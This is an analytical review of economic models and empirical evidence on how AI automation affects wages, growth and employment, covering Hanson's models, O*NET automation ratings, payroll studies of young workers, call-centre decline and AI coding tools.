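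| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| 18% or more | 0% |

Up to 9 percent, faster automation raises wages faster. Beyond 9 percent, investment can't keep up. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow but output grows faster, so workers' share of income heads toward zero. (The paper gives the limit as one, which doesn't fit its own growth rates.)

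If human tasks have a maximum complexity, perhaps because the brain has limited computing power, machines eventually reach that maximum and wages collapse no matter how much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation over 20 years and over 5 years. In the slower case, wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete, while in the faster case they collapse after about three years. With the paper's starting values, wages end up at about 36 percent of their original level. Output then grows by 18 percent a year.

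In another simulation, AI automates a large share of tasks within a few years, but a long tail of hard tasks remains. Wages collapse at first, then start growing again around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make workers scarce.

The 18 percent growth rate assumes that fully automated capital produces half of its own value each year. Subtracting 10 percent for wear and 4 percent for people's impatience leaves 36 percent, and their reluctance to postpone consumption halves that. If capital produced only 30 percent of its value, growth would be 8 percent. So the figure depends mostly on an assumed yield for an economy nobody has observed.

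Scarce resources worsen the outlook for wages and growth. When Korinek and Suh assume that 10 percent of income goes to a fixed resource such as minerals, wages peak after about 10 years, even at the slow 1 percent rate of automation. After about 25 years labour is no longer scarce, and growth eventually stops.

### The price of a machine worker

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider full automation with no improvement in technology or in computer prices. The economy grows only because it reinvests part of its output in machine workers and equipment:

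growth rate = 1,262 × s × c^(−0.7)

Growth exceeds 30 percent a year when adding one machine worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the fraction of output that people save. The $150,000 constant comes from American output, capital and employment in 2019.

For a brain that needs 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, they put the cost c at $15,000, so saving 20 percent of output would be enough for explosive growth. At 10^16 FLOP/s, the cost is $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. They therefore call explosive growth unlikely in that case at current prices.

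However, the $15,000 is too low for this formula. It is based on the operations a chip performs per dollar over its whole life, so it covers only one year of a machine worker's computing. Adding a worker means paying for all three years the chip is expected to last, or $45,000.

Chips have also become cheaper since 2023. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grows 49 percent a year. If the whole cost has fallen at that pace, the $45,000 would now be about $14,000. Renting Nvidia H100s at September's price of $3.28 an hour would instead cost about $54,000 over three years. The table assumes people save 27 percent of output, roughly the world average.

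| Prices | Cost at 10^15 FLOP/s | Growth per year | Cost at 10^16 FLOP/s | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, as published | $15,000 | 41% | $150,000 | 8% |
| 2023, three years of computing | $45,000 | 19% | $450,000 | 4% |
| 2026, if the chip trend held | $14,000 | 43% | $140,000 | 9% |
| 2026, at September's H100 rent | $54,000 | 17% | $540,000 | 3% |

Better chips roughly cancel the correction, so the published conclusion still holds for 2026. Growth could pass 30 percent if replacing a worker takes 10^15 FLOP/s, but not if it takes 10^16.

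These figures do not include depreciation. If chips lost 30 percent of their value each year, growth would be about 21 percentage points lower, leaving 22 percent growth in the best 2026 case and none at 10^16. Delays in turning savings into working machines could reduce growth by another two-fifths. The costs also leave out robot bodies.

But the calculation holds computer prices constant. If prices keep falling at the recent rate, each tenfold increase in the computing a worker needs delays the same growth by less than six years.

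Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines several of these limits in one simulation. Investment buys computing, computing lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.61. Under these defaults, if machine work became practically unlimited on 90 percent of tasks, output would rise about 45-fold if displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks and tenfold if they left the labour force. Both figures exclude any gains from building more ordinary capital.

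*GATE* also makes rapid investment expensive, which Hanson's model does not. If the world spent the full value of its existing capital on new capital in one year, it would waste about 70 percent of the money. Computing capacity is even harder to expand quickly because chip factories take about two years to build.

Even so, the default results are extreme. Epoch AI reports that the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, half of what all the world's workers earn in a year. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* points out that world output grows by 23 percent in 2027 on the default path. Epoch AI concedes that the model makes some unrealistic predictions, partly because it assumes that AI without a body can replace people at every task.

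The simulation finds the best plan for an all-knowing planner, and nobody invested anything like $25 trillion in 2025. If growth in 2027 falls far short of 23 percent, the missing investment could explain it, so the shortfall would be weak evidence against the rest of the model.

### When machines do the research

If machines did research as well as ordinary work, more output would pay for more research, and better technology would raise output again.

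Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that each 1 percent of sustained growth in American research effort yields about 0.32 percent of growth in technology. Growth accelerates without limit if this number plus the exponents on all inputs that investment can increase is more than 1. In Hanson's model, the exponents on labour, computers and other capital add up to 0.77 once machines can supply the labour. The total is 1.09, so if machines could do all of the research, growth in his economy would keep accelerating instead of settling at 45 percent.

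That margin is narrow, because growth would not explode if the research number were 0.2. Aghion and colleagues also doubt that smarter researchers would avoid the problem. They compare research to fishing, where AI may improve the fisherman but "would not change what is in the pond".

Their paper finds that bottlenecks matter here as well. With an elasticity below 1, human labour limits growth until machines can do every task. At exactly 1, growth can become infinite in finite time even if machines do only half the tasks in production and half in research, provided that better technology raises output strongly enough. In his own copy of the paper, Jones has since marked the last step of the published proof as wrong and credited Trammell with a correct one.

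### What human skills would be worth

Restrepo, in *We Wont Be Missed*, starts from a simple equation for each kind of work:

work done = people + computing / α

Here α is the amount of computing needed to replace one person at a given kind of work. When computing is abundant, the wage for that work approaches α times the value of a unit of computing. If replacing a clerk takes 10^15 FLOP/s and replacing a surgeon takes 10^16, the surgeon ends up earning ten times as much as the clerk. The same equation holds only for the border job in Hanson's border-job model, but eventually holds for every skill in Restrepo's model.

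Better software would not necessarily lower wages in this model. If it halved α for all work, each unit of computing would do twice as much and be worth twice as much, so wages would stay the same. Clerks' pay would fall relative to everyone else's if the software halved α only for clerical work.

Restrepo also separates bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that computing might go to fusion power or asteroid defence, "leaving large parts of the labor market unchanged".

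Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, sorts the possible effects on wages by whether doubling all inputs doubles output, and by whether machines are perfect substitutes for people or people still add something of their own. The table assumes plentiful capital and technology that improves all machines equally.

| Doubling all inputs | People still add something | Machines replace people perfectly |
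|---|---|---|
| Less than doubles output | Unclear | Wages fall |
| Doubles output | Wages rise | Unclear |
| More than doubles output | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Hanson's model belongs in the top right cell. Trammell thinks the cell below it is the one people most often get wrong. In his example, capital can serve either as robots or as equipment that people and robots use, and wages depend on how much robots cost relative to that equipment.

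Erdil and Besiroglu put American capital at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million. By a rough calculation from these figures, with labour earning 70 percent of income, robots become worth buying when they cost less than about $990,000 each. Wages would fall to about half their pre-robot level if robots cost $100,000 each, and to about a quarter at $10,000. In Hanson's model, a tenfold fall in the price of machines cuts wages tenfold because the interest rate stays fixed. In this calculation, cheap robots raise the return on all capital, which offsets much of the fall in wages.

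Trammell also criticises the low wage in Korinek and Suh's automated economy. They fit an equation to today's economy, then change one of its numbers to make machines perfect substitutes for workers while holding another fixed. He argues that holding a different number fixed would be just as reasonable and could give any wage. This objection undermines their 36 percent figure but not their finding that wages stop growing.

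Two newer models examine which workers lose from automation. Marginal Revolution's *A new economic model of AI and automation* (2026) describes one that separates intelligence work from physical work. Computing gets cheaper much faster than physical equipment, so automation pushes people into physical jobs. Extra intelligence then adds less and less because physical work limits what it can produce. In the main simulation, wages rise and later fall. Wages can fall in the model only if the share of people employed in intelligence work is shrinking.

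Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026), in *Automation and Polarization*, rank tasks by complexity and workers by skill. When low-skilled workers' wages are low and machines are expensive to use for simple tasks, automation starts with tasks of middling complexity. As machines improve, jobs and pay become more polarised, and real wages fall for the workers whose strengths are most like the machines', though the average wage might not show these losses at all.

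### Comparing the models with Hanson's

In all of these models, as in Hanson's, if machines can do every job and factories can keep making more of them, output grows mainly through machines and workers' share of income falls toward zero. The models differ in how fast output grows, what happens to wages and how long the fall in workers' share takes.

| Disagreement | What causes it | What can be measured now |
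|---|---|---|
| Growth after full automation: 45% in Hanson, 18% in Korinek and Suh | Hanson's computers keep getting cheaper, while Korinek and Suh rely on a high yield from reinvested capital | Chip prices; today's return on capital, which may not carry over |
| Wages after full automation: near zero in Hanson, never below the old level in Restrepo | Whether people and machines compete for land and other fixed resources | The share of income that goes to natural resources, currently small |
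| Growth before full automation: ordinary in Aghion and colleagues, possibly explosive in Erdil and Besiroglu | The elasticity between tasks and the speed of automation | The elasticity between capital and labour, but not between human and automated tasks |
| Whether growth keeps accelerating | How quickly ideas get harder to find | Past returns to human research |

Prices are the easiest of these to follow. Anyone can compare the cost of chips and robots with that of ordinary equipment, and firms that use AI can record what it costs to finish a job they used to pay someone to do, without estimating how much computing a brain performs.

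In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, Trammell (2025) argues that measured growth can slow even while the economy's productive capacity grows faster. Statisticians weight each product by what people currently spend on it, so making far more of the older, cheap goods adds little to measured growth if most spending has moved to new ones.

The hardest input to measure is how widely tasks differ in the computing they need. Official task lists are too coarse to show this. The American occupational database lists "teach theories, principles, and methods of economics" as a single task, but Korinek and Suh break it into many smaller ones, from preparing slides to reading students' faces, and some of these may be far harder for a machine than others. *GATE* assumes by default that running AI on the hardest task takes a billion times as much computing as on the easiest,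 and lets users set this ratio anywhere from ten million to a hundred billion.

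## A test on United States jobs from 1999 to 2019

O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, describes more than 900 occupations and includes ratings of how automated each one is. Economists can use these ratings to check whether automation has sped up or reached new kinds of work.

Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that he would like someone to track the automation of American jobs as a possible proxy for AI progress. That December, Scholl and Hanson (2019) did so for 1999 to 2019 in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*. They wanted to know whether new technology, especially deep learning, had changed the amount of automation or which jobs it affected. Forecasts of large job losses were common then. At a Democratic presidential debate in October 2019, a moderator cited a study warning that automation could eliminate about a quarter of American jobs within ten years. Hanson argues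 in his blog post *Automation* that most revolutions grow out of earlier trends, so an automation revolution should already have left signs in the data.

### Asking workers about their jobs

The ratings come from one question in the *Work Context Questionnaire*, "How automated is your current job?" The five answers run from "not at all automated" to "completely automated". Usually 20 to 40 workers answer for each occupation, according to *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (Freeman, Ganguli and Handel, 2020). Where workers are hard to find, the survey uses "occupation experts". These experts need five years' experience in the occupation as a worker, trainer or supervisor (O*NET, 2015).

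Many of the raters were ordinary workers, although Scholl and Hanson call their data "expert reports". The data contain 1,505 reports on 832 types of job, an average of fewer than two per job in twenty years, because the survey updates only about a hundred occupations a year. At most 673 of the reports can show how a job changed, since the first report on each job has no earlier one to compare it with.

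### What automated jobs have in common

Scholl and Hanson first predicted the ratings from each job's pay, its number of workers and two published scores of its vulnerability to future automation. These four variables explained about 15 percent of the variation between jobs. They then searched 251 other job features in the database, and the best 25 explained about 55 percent. With those 25 in the model, pay, number of workers and the vulnerability scores added little.

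When a model explains 15 percent of the variation, its errors are typically only 8 percent smaller than those from predicting the average for every job. At 55 percent, they are about a third smaller. Choosing the best 25 of 251 features exaggerates the fit somewhat, but a rough calculation suggests that the best 25 of 251 random features would explain only 7 to 13 percent of the variation.

The strongest predictor was "Pace Determined By Speed Of Equipment", which is high for someone who packs bottles as they come off a machine. Hanson (2019), in *Automation As Colonization Wave*, quotes the paper's explanations for this feature and several others:

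| Job feature | Automation rating | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pace set by equipment | Higher | The worker coordinates closely with a machine |
| Repeating the same tasks | Higher | The job has many small, similar tasks |
| Controlled indoor environment | Higher | Machines work better in calm, stable places |
| Frequent letters and memos | Higher | These tend to be short and standardised |
| Physical closeness to other people | Lower | Human interactions are complex, and machines could hurt someone |
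| Creative thinking, innovation, mathematics | Lower | Simple machines tend to be bad at them |

The strongest predictor of automation is partly a measure of existing automation. Someone who has to keep up with a bottling machine already has a partly automated job, so this predictor is better at describing automated jobs than at identifying which jobs will be automated next.

The same features predicted automation equally well throughout the twenty years. If deep learning had already automated a lot of work, new predictors should have appeared, perhaps for jobs that involve recognising images or speech. The average automation rating also did not change significantly.

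The features of the jobs did become more suitable for automation, by enough to raise the predicted rating by about a third of a standard deviation. That would move a typical job from the middle of the ranking to about the 63rd percentile. Scholl and Hanson could not rule out that people's standards had drifted, in which case automation may have increased greatly without raising the ratings. For example, a secretary who considered a word processor automation in 1999 might have seen it as ordinary office equipment by 2019.

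On average, pay and employment in jobs that became more automated neither rose nor fell relative to other jobs. In the first version of the study, one of the six effects tested was statistically significant, suggesting that employment rose with automation. But six tests at the usual 5 percent threshold have about a one in four chance of producing at least one such result by luck.

Pay and employment tended to rise or fall together, which suggests that changes in employers' demand mattered more than changes in the supply of workers. When demand for a job rose, its education level tended to fall, perhaps because employers short of staff became less choosy.

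### How automation spreads between tasks

Hanson explains the change in job features by arguing that automating one task makes neighbouring tasks easier to automate. He compares this to settlers moving across a continent. Few people wanted to clear land far from anyone who could buy their crops, so new farms appeared mostly near existing ones. Settlement could keep spreading for generations without any improvement in farming methods.

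He calls two tasks neighbours if the same person tends to do both, if information or objects pass from one to the other, or if they happen close together. A task is easier to automate when its inputs are regular, its results are easy to judge and its surroundings are stable. Automating a neighbouring task tends to improve all three conditions.

Suppose a warehouse clerk copies handwritten delivery slips into a ledger, a colleague compares the ledger with the orders, and a third person pays the suppliers. If suppliers start printing barcodes, a scanner can replace the copying. The scanner records every delivery in a database in the same format, so one program can compare deliveries with orders and another can send the payments. Both programs might have existed for years, but the warehouse had no reliable data for them to use.

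Growth in automation can therefore come more from the delayed effects of earlier technology than from new technology. Here, automating one job reduces the human advantage at the jobs next to it, whereas in the border-job model each job has a fixed place in the line. Automation could thus continue for decades even if computers stopped improving, and a sudden improvement might take decades to have its full effect.

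Some changes in employment have been this gradual. According to Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), agriculture's share of US employment fell steadily by about 20 percent per decade from 1880 to 1970, a total drop of almost 90 percent. But automation need not spread smoothly. In a note also titled *Automation As Colonization Wave*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that firms organised around human workers hold automation back, and that a crisis can make it spread abruptly. Similarly, Aaronson and Phelan (2020), in *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets*, found that after the 2008 financial crisis, automation of low-wage work sped up, spread to more jobs and reduced employment in routine ones. Hanson agrees that progress can be uneven, as when settlers cross a mountain range and find a fertile valley.

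The study did not test this explanation directly, because it did not record which tasks were neighbours. Managers might also have standardised work to make training cheaper or to move the work abroad, which would have changed job features in much the same way. A better test would follow individual workplaces to see whether tasks were automated soon after their neighbours.

Freeman and his colleagues' results also fit the explanation poorly. Between 2005 and 2015, the share of workers who said keeping pace with equipment was very important fell from 18.6 to 16.5 percent, mostly within occupations. If automation was spreading to neighbouring tasks, more people should have been working at a machine's pace. But these figures cover a shorter period and only 371 occupations, and give more weight to occupations with more workers. Scholl and Hanson's result also depends on 25 features together, so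 the others could have moved enough to outweigh this one.

### Later work with the same ratings

Two other studies of the ratings also found no acceleration. Freeman and his colleagues found that the share of workers in highly or completely automated jobs fell from 17.4 to 14.3 percent between 2005 and 2015. How automated an occupation was in 2005 explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how its share of employment changed over the next ten years.

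Sampson, in *Predicting Job Automation*, compared ratings from 2011 and 2023 for 397 jobs. Ratings fell for 61 percent of the jobs, and the average drop was 0.12 points on the five-point scale. He also tested a well-known forecast by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who had estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation by computers. They judged 70 jobs by hand, then trained a program to extend those judgments to 702. Their scores explained about 10 percent of the variation in the 2023 ratings, but none of the change since 2011. The 2011 ratings explained 46 percent of the 2023 variation.

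The forecast also did badly for some office work. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) looks at four categories of work, including payroll and tax preparation, that Frey and Osborne had rated at least 97 percent likely to be computerised. Combined employment in the four grew 19 percent over the next seven years.

Sampson's most surprising result was that less automated jobs tended to become more automated, while highly automated jobs tended to become less so. He suggests that the easy opportunities to automate had run out in highly automated jobs, or that AI was moving into skilled work. Random error could explain much of the pattern, though. If a job's few dozen raters happened to give unusually high answers in 2011, the next group would probably give lower ones, even if the job hadn't changed.

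Random error also makes Scholl and Hanson's result on pay and employment less informative. It makes up a larger share of the change between two ratings than of either rating alone, and it could make a moderate effect of automation on wages look like no effect.

The survey also misses work that people no longer do. When websites replace most travel agents, the survey covers only the agents who remain, whose work may be the least automated. Sampson cites official figures showing that from 2001 to 2017 the number of telephone operators fell 90 percent, telemarketers 61 percent and travel agents 45 percent.

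### Losses within the averages

Such losses can coexist with an average effect near zero if employment grows in other automated jobs. *A Data-Driven Exploration of the Race between Human Labor and Machines* breaks the same automation ratings down into 15 types of task. Between 2008 and 2020, general physical tasks became more automated, and the share of employment in jobs that relied on them fell. Management and interpersonal tasks also became more automated, but employment shifted towards jobs that relied on them. The estimates of how automated each task is come from the ratings of jobs that need it, so they are better for comparing tasks than for measuring automation in absolute terms.

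In *No Recent Automation Revolution*, Hanson allows that there may be effects in narrow categories, such as jobs that use robots, that do not show up in the overall figures.

People can also lose out in an occupation that is growing. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) used patents and job descriptions to measure workers' exposure to new technology, then followed individual earnings in US administrative records. Exposure to labour-saving technology predicted lower earnings and more job losses for all kinds of worker. Technology that made labour more productive raised employment and total pay in an occupation, but people already working there tended to fall behind in earnings, especially if they were older or highly paid. The gains presumably went to new workers with newer skills. Scholl and Hanson's data describe jobs, so they cannot show whether the person who held a job in 1999 benefited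 from its later growth.

### Why low automation is a poor guide to high automation

Scholl and Hanson conclude that "workers have little to fear if such a revolution does come". This goes far beyond their evidence, because automation in most jobs was still modest. Sampson reports average automation ratings of about 2.2 out of 5. Workers who lost tasks to machines could usually find other tasks, in the same job or elsewhere, but this would be much harder if machines did nearly everything.

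In Hanson's model, the wage is proportional to output per person times the fraction of jobs that people still do. If machines go from doing 20 percent of job types to 25 percent, output per person has to grow 7 percent to keep wages from falling, but if they go from 90 to 95 percent, it has to double. Wages can also rise for years before they collapse, as in Korinek and Suh's example.

Comparing jobs with one another can also miss an effect on all workers' pay. In Hanson's model, all workers earn the same wage, so displaced workers lower pay in every job. More automated jobs would then pay no less than others, even if automation had made every worker poorer, and Scholl and Hanson's method could find no link between automation and pay.

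Scholl and Hanson's study is better evidence about the speed of automation than about its eventual effects. It gives good reason to doubt that deep learning had transformed American work by 2019, but language models have since changed which jobs machines can help with or take over. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares two estimates, made about ten years apart, of which occupations are exposed to automation. More exposed jobs tended to be less satisfying and meaningful in the older estimate, but not in the newer one, which takes language models into account. Creative thinking and mathematics, which were associated with low automation in Scholl and Hanson's data, may no longer protect a job.

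In May 2025 Hanson noted on his post that, according to Scholl, five more years of data had changed the results little. But at a hundred updates a year, only about a fifth of occupations could have received a new rating between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and the end of 2024. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) used official employment and wage figures instead, and found that jobs with high Frey–Osborne scores had weaker employment than low-risk jobs from 2019 to 2024, although wages rose in both groups.

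The database may eventually track AI more closely. *Indexing the Impact of AI* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) proposes 16 new measures of AI's impact for the database's managers to consider. Of the 19 main studies the paper reviews, 16 already used the database to estimate AI's effects on work.

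## Jobs, wages and output since language models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so economists now have about four years of payroll records, sales figures and national accounts from the period in which language models spread.

### What the first four years should look like

If jobs vary as widely as Hanson's account of gradual displacement requires, machines should take over a small and fairly steady fraction of job types each year. At 1.2 percent a year, the rate in the millionfold case of his border-job model, they would have taken over about 5 percent of job types since ChatGPT's release. A few occupations would shrink, most of their workers would find other jobs, and national figures for unemployment, pay and output would look ordinary.

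A sudden break would be almost invisible until it began, and then many occupations would shrink at the same time. In Hanson's simplest model, machines' share of jobs rises from a quarter to three quarters in about three years.

Third, wages may rise and later fall. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, because the tasks left to people become scarce and valuable. Wages then collapse, although the years before would look good for workers.

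All three views are therefore compatible with low unemployment and growing pay in 2026, so national averages do little to show which is right. Data on which workers are losing out, how quickly, and what happens to the pay of those who keep their jobs are more useful.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. It uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models.

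The data showed no widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed group grew about 4 percent.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew about 10 percent in the two most exposed groups.

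This doesn't show in the overall figures because few workers are that young. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups. The shortfall therefore amounts to less than 1.2 percent of the jobs in the sample.

The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, by at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones. Widespread dismissals would have made departures more likely.

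The study also distinguishes between AI use that substitutes for workers and use that complements them, based on Anthropic's data on what people ask its model Claude to do. In some occupations people mostly hand Claude whole tasks (automating use), while in others they mostly work through tasks with it (complementary use). For each standard deviation of additional automating use, employment of the youngest workers grew about 10 percentage points less. Complementary use was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40.

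Experience may protect workers because much of what it teaches is unwritten. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations they scored as more dependent on knowledge learned through practice. The insurance adjuster has this kind of knowledge, which a language model trained on manuals lacks. The finding held after adjusting for education, but the matching finding for young workers in jobs that rely on textbook knowledge did not.

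### Why other studies find little or nothing

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among other workers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, contrasts this with a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. The rate in June 2026 was 4.2 percent, and McCrory does not expect AI to raise it noticeably within a year.

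Both results can be right, because they count different people. Official surveys assign an unemployed person to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who has never had a job has no occupation in these surveys, so a comparison of exposed and unexposed occupations leaves out many people employers have stopped hiring. Other graduates take a job in a shop or stay at university and never count as unemployed. McCrory's comparison also covers workers of all ages, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no gap among older workers.

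The estimate also depends on which firms are sampled. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than average, and exposed occupations are overrepresented. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed groups was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was 2.2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ for education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights its survey. The effect therefore looks real in office industries, but the 19 percent estimate does not apply to the whole country.

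Education is the biggest problem for the AI explanation. Exposed jobs tend to need a degree, and the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 points to 9. In a second version of the sample, the adjusted gap is 6 points and no longer statistically significant. But the adjustment may hide part of AI's effect, because if language models are best at what people learn from lectures and textbooks, graduate jobs are where AI should do the most damage.

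The gap was also changing before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed, then fell about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise and were complete by November 2022. A return to normal should have ended there, but relative employment fell about 17 points further.

Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo attributes weak junior hiring to a labour market in which employers hire and fire little. This hurts newcomers most, since they have no job to keep. A hiring freeze would also hurt people in their early twenties more if their work requires a degree, because they start later. Yet Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree. Lambert and Schindler found that the spread of remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure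 and weak junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson's team applied the same method to payroll data as closely as they could, the link remained. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that the pattern isn't going away, whatever its cause.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) leaves open how much of the gap AI caused. The strongest reason to think AI caused some of it is that three patterns occur together: the gap appears where AI is used to automate work rather than wherever AI is used, it affects the young most, and it kept widening after interest rates had peaked. Rival explanations each account for only one or two of these patterns.

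### Call centres

Language models are good at answering customers' questions, so call centres should be among the first places to show displacement. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, but in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, other office work kept growing while call centres stalled or shrank, so a general slump is an unlikely cause.

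A fall of 5.3 percent in under three years is about 2 percent a year, almost the same rate at which agriculture's share of American employment fell for ninety years. So far, one of the occupations most exposed to language models is shrinking at a historically ordinary pace. The decline may speed up, because the latest quarter had the steepest drop yet, and the head of one large operator has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent.

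Only 10.8 percent of workers who change jobs in the middle-income countries move up to technical support, software or similar work, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Displacement can therefore lower people's pay without adding to unemployment.

The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the outsourcing industry in the Philippines, a major base for call centres, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing. This seems to contradict the evidence above, but the figure includes information technology and other business services as well as call centres. Work may also be moving there from rich countries as firms everywhere cut costs, so employment there could grow while the world total falls.

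### From code to software that people use

In programming, a large gain on one task can shrink before it reaches a customer. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) study more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They match each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compare what the two did next.

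The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests the next few lines, an interactive agent edits files while the developer watches, and an autonomous agent works on a task alone and returns the finished changes. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, which are saved sets of related changes, by about 40 percent. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140 percent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent. The table shows the combined effect of all three at each stage of the work.

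| Stage | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Between a commit and a release, someone has to decide whether the change is worth having, check that it works with everyone else's changes, fix what it breaks and judge whether the whole program is ready for users. People still do most of this work. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled when output doubled.

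Demirer and colleagues treat each stage as a combination of what arrives from the stage before and the effort people add to it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a very poor replacement for review. Their model gives a limit on how much unlimited code could help the next stage if human effort there stayed the same:

largest possible increase = (1/(1 − θ))^(σ/(1 − σ))

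σ is the elasticity, and θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1 percent more from the stage before. With σ at 0.25, the exponent is one third, and unlimited free code raises the next stage's output by only 26 percent if θ is 0.5 but slightly more than doubles it if θ is 0.9.

However, workers can change tasks. If half of a team used to write code and all of them switch to reviewing it, human effort at the review stage doubles and the limit rises from 1.26 to about 2.5 times. The 30 percent increase in releases may therefore reflect how little time firms have had to reorganise. AI could also take over more of the reviewing, which would move the bottleneck again.

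If it held for the whole economy, an elasticity this low would imply much smaller output gains from automation than the roughly 0.61 that *GATE* assumes. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, making machine work unlimited on 90 percent of tasks raises output 100-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, but only about 22-fold at 0.25. However, the low elasticity estimate covers only the software industry and the first few years of a new tool.

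The gain shrinks again when programs reach the public. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, and the increase has accelerated sharply on Apple's App Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four, and a growing share never attracts even a modest audience. The study doesn't establish whether the extra apps are not very good or people have not discovered them yet. It also leaves out the software that companies write for themselves, where AI may be saving money.

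Developers who adopt a tool may be about to start a busy period anyway, which would exaggerate the tool's effect. To guard against this, the researchers matched people on their previous twelve weeks of activity and ran the same test on tools without AI. The comparison between stages is still more reliable than the size of any one effect, because a busy period should raise releases along with commits.

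### Output, productivity and pay

If programmers, who are among the heaviest users of AI, release 30 percent more software but people don't use more of it, the national accounts should show very little effect so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) call the effects on the labour market small and somewhat mixed. They find that most of the recent rise in productivity growth began before generative AI spread. They also cite the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as an example of AI speeding up research, but AI has still barely changed output per hour.

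Quarterly productivity figures are too erratic to support many conclusions. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* reports that productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the preliminary figures for output and hours in the second quarter of 2026 imply a rate of only about 1.4 percent.

Brynjolfsson argued in early 2026 that a productivity take-off was finally visible. Official statisticians had just cut their estimate of American job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 (Fortune, 2026), which meant that fewer new workers had produced the year's output. Slok saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation. Weak job growth alone is little evidence that AI is replacing workers. Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) points out in the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that the labour force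 had also barely grown, and employers can't add many workers when few new ones are looking for jobs.

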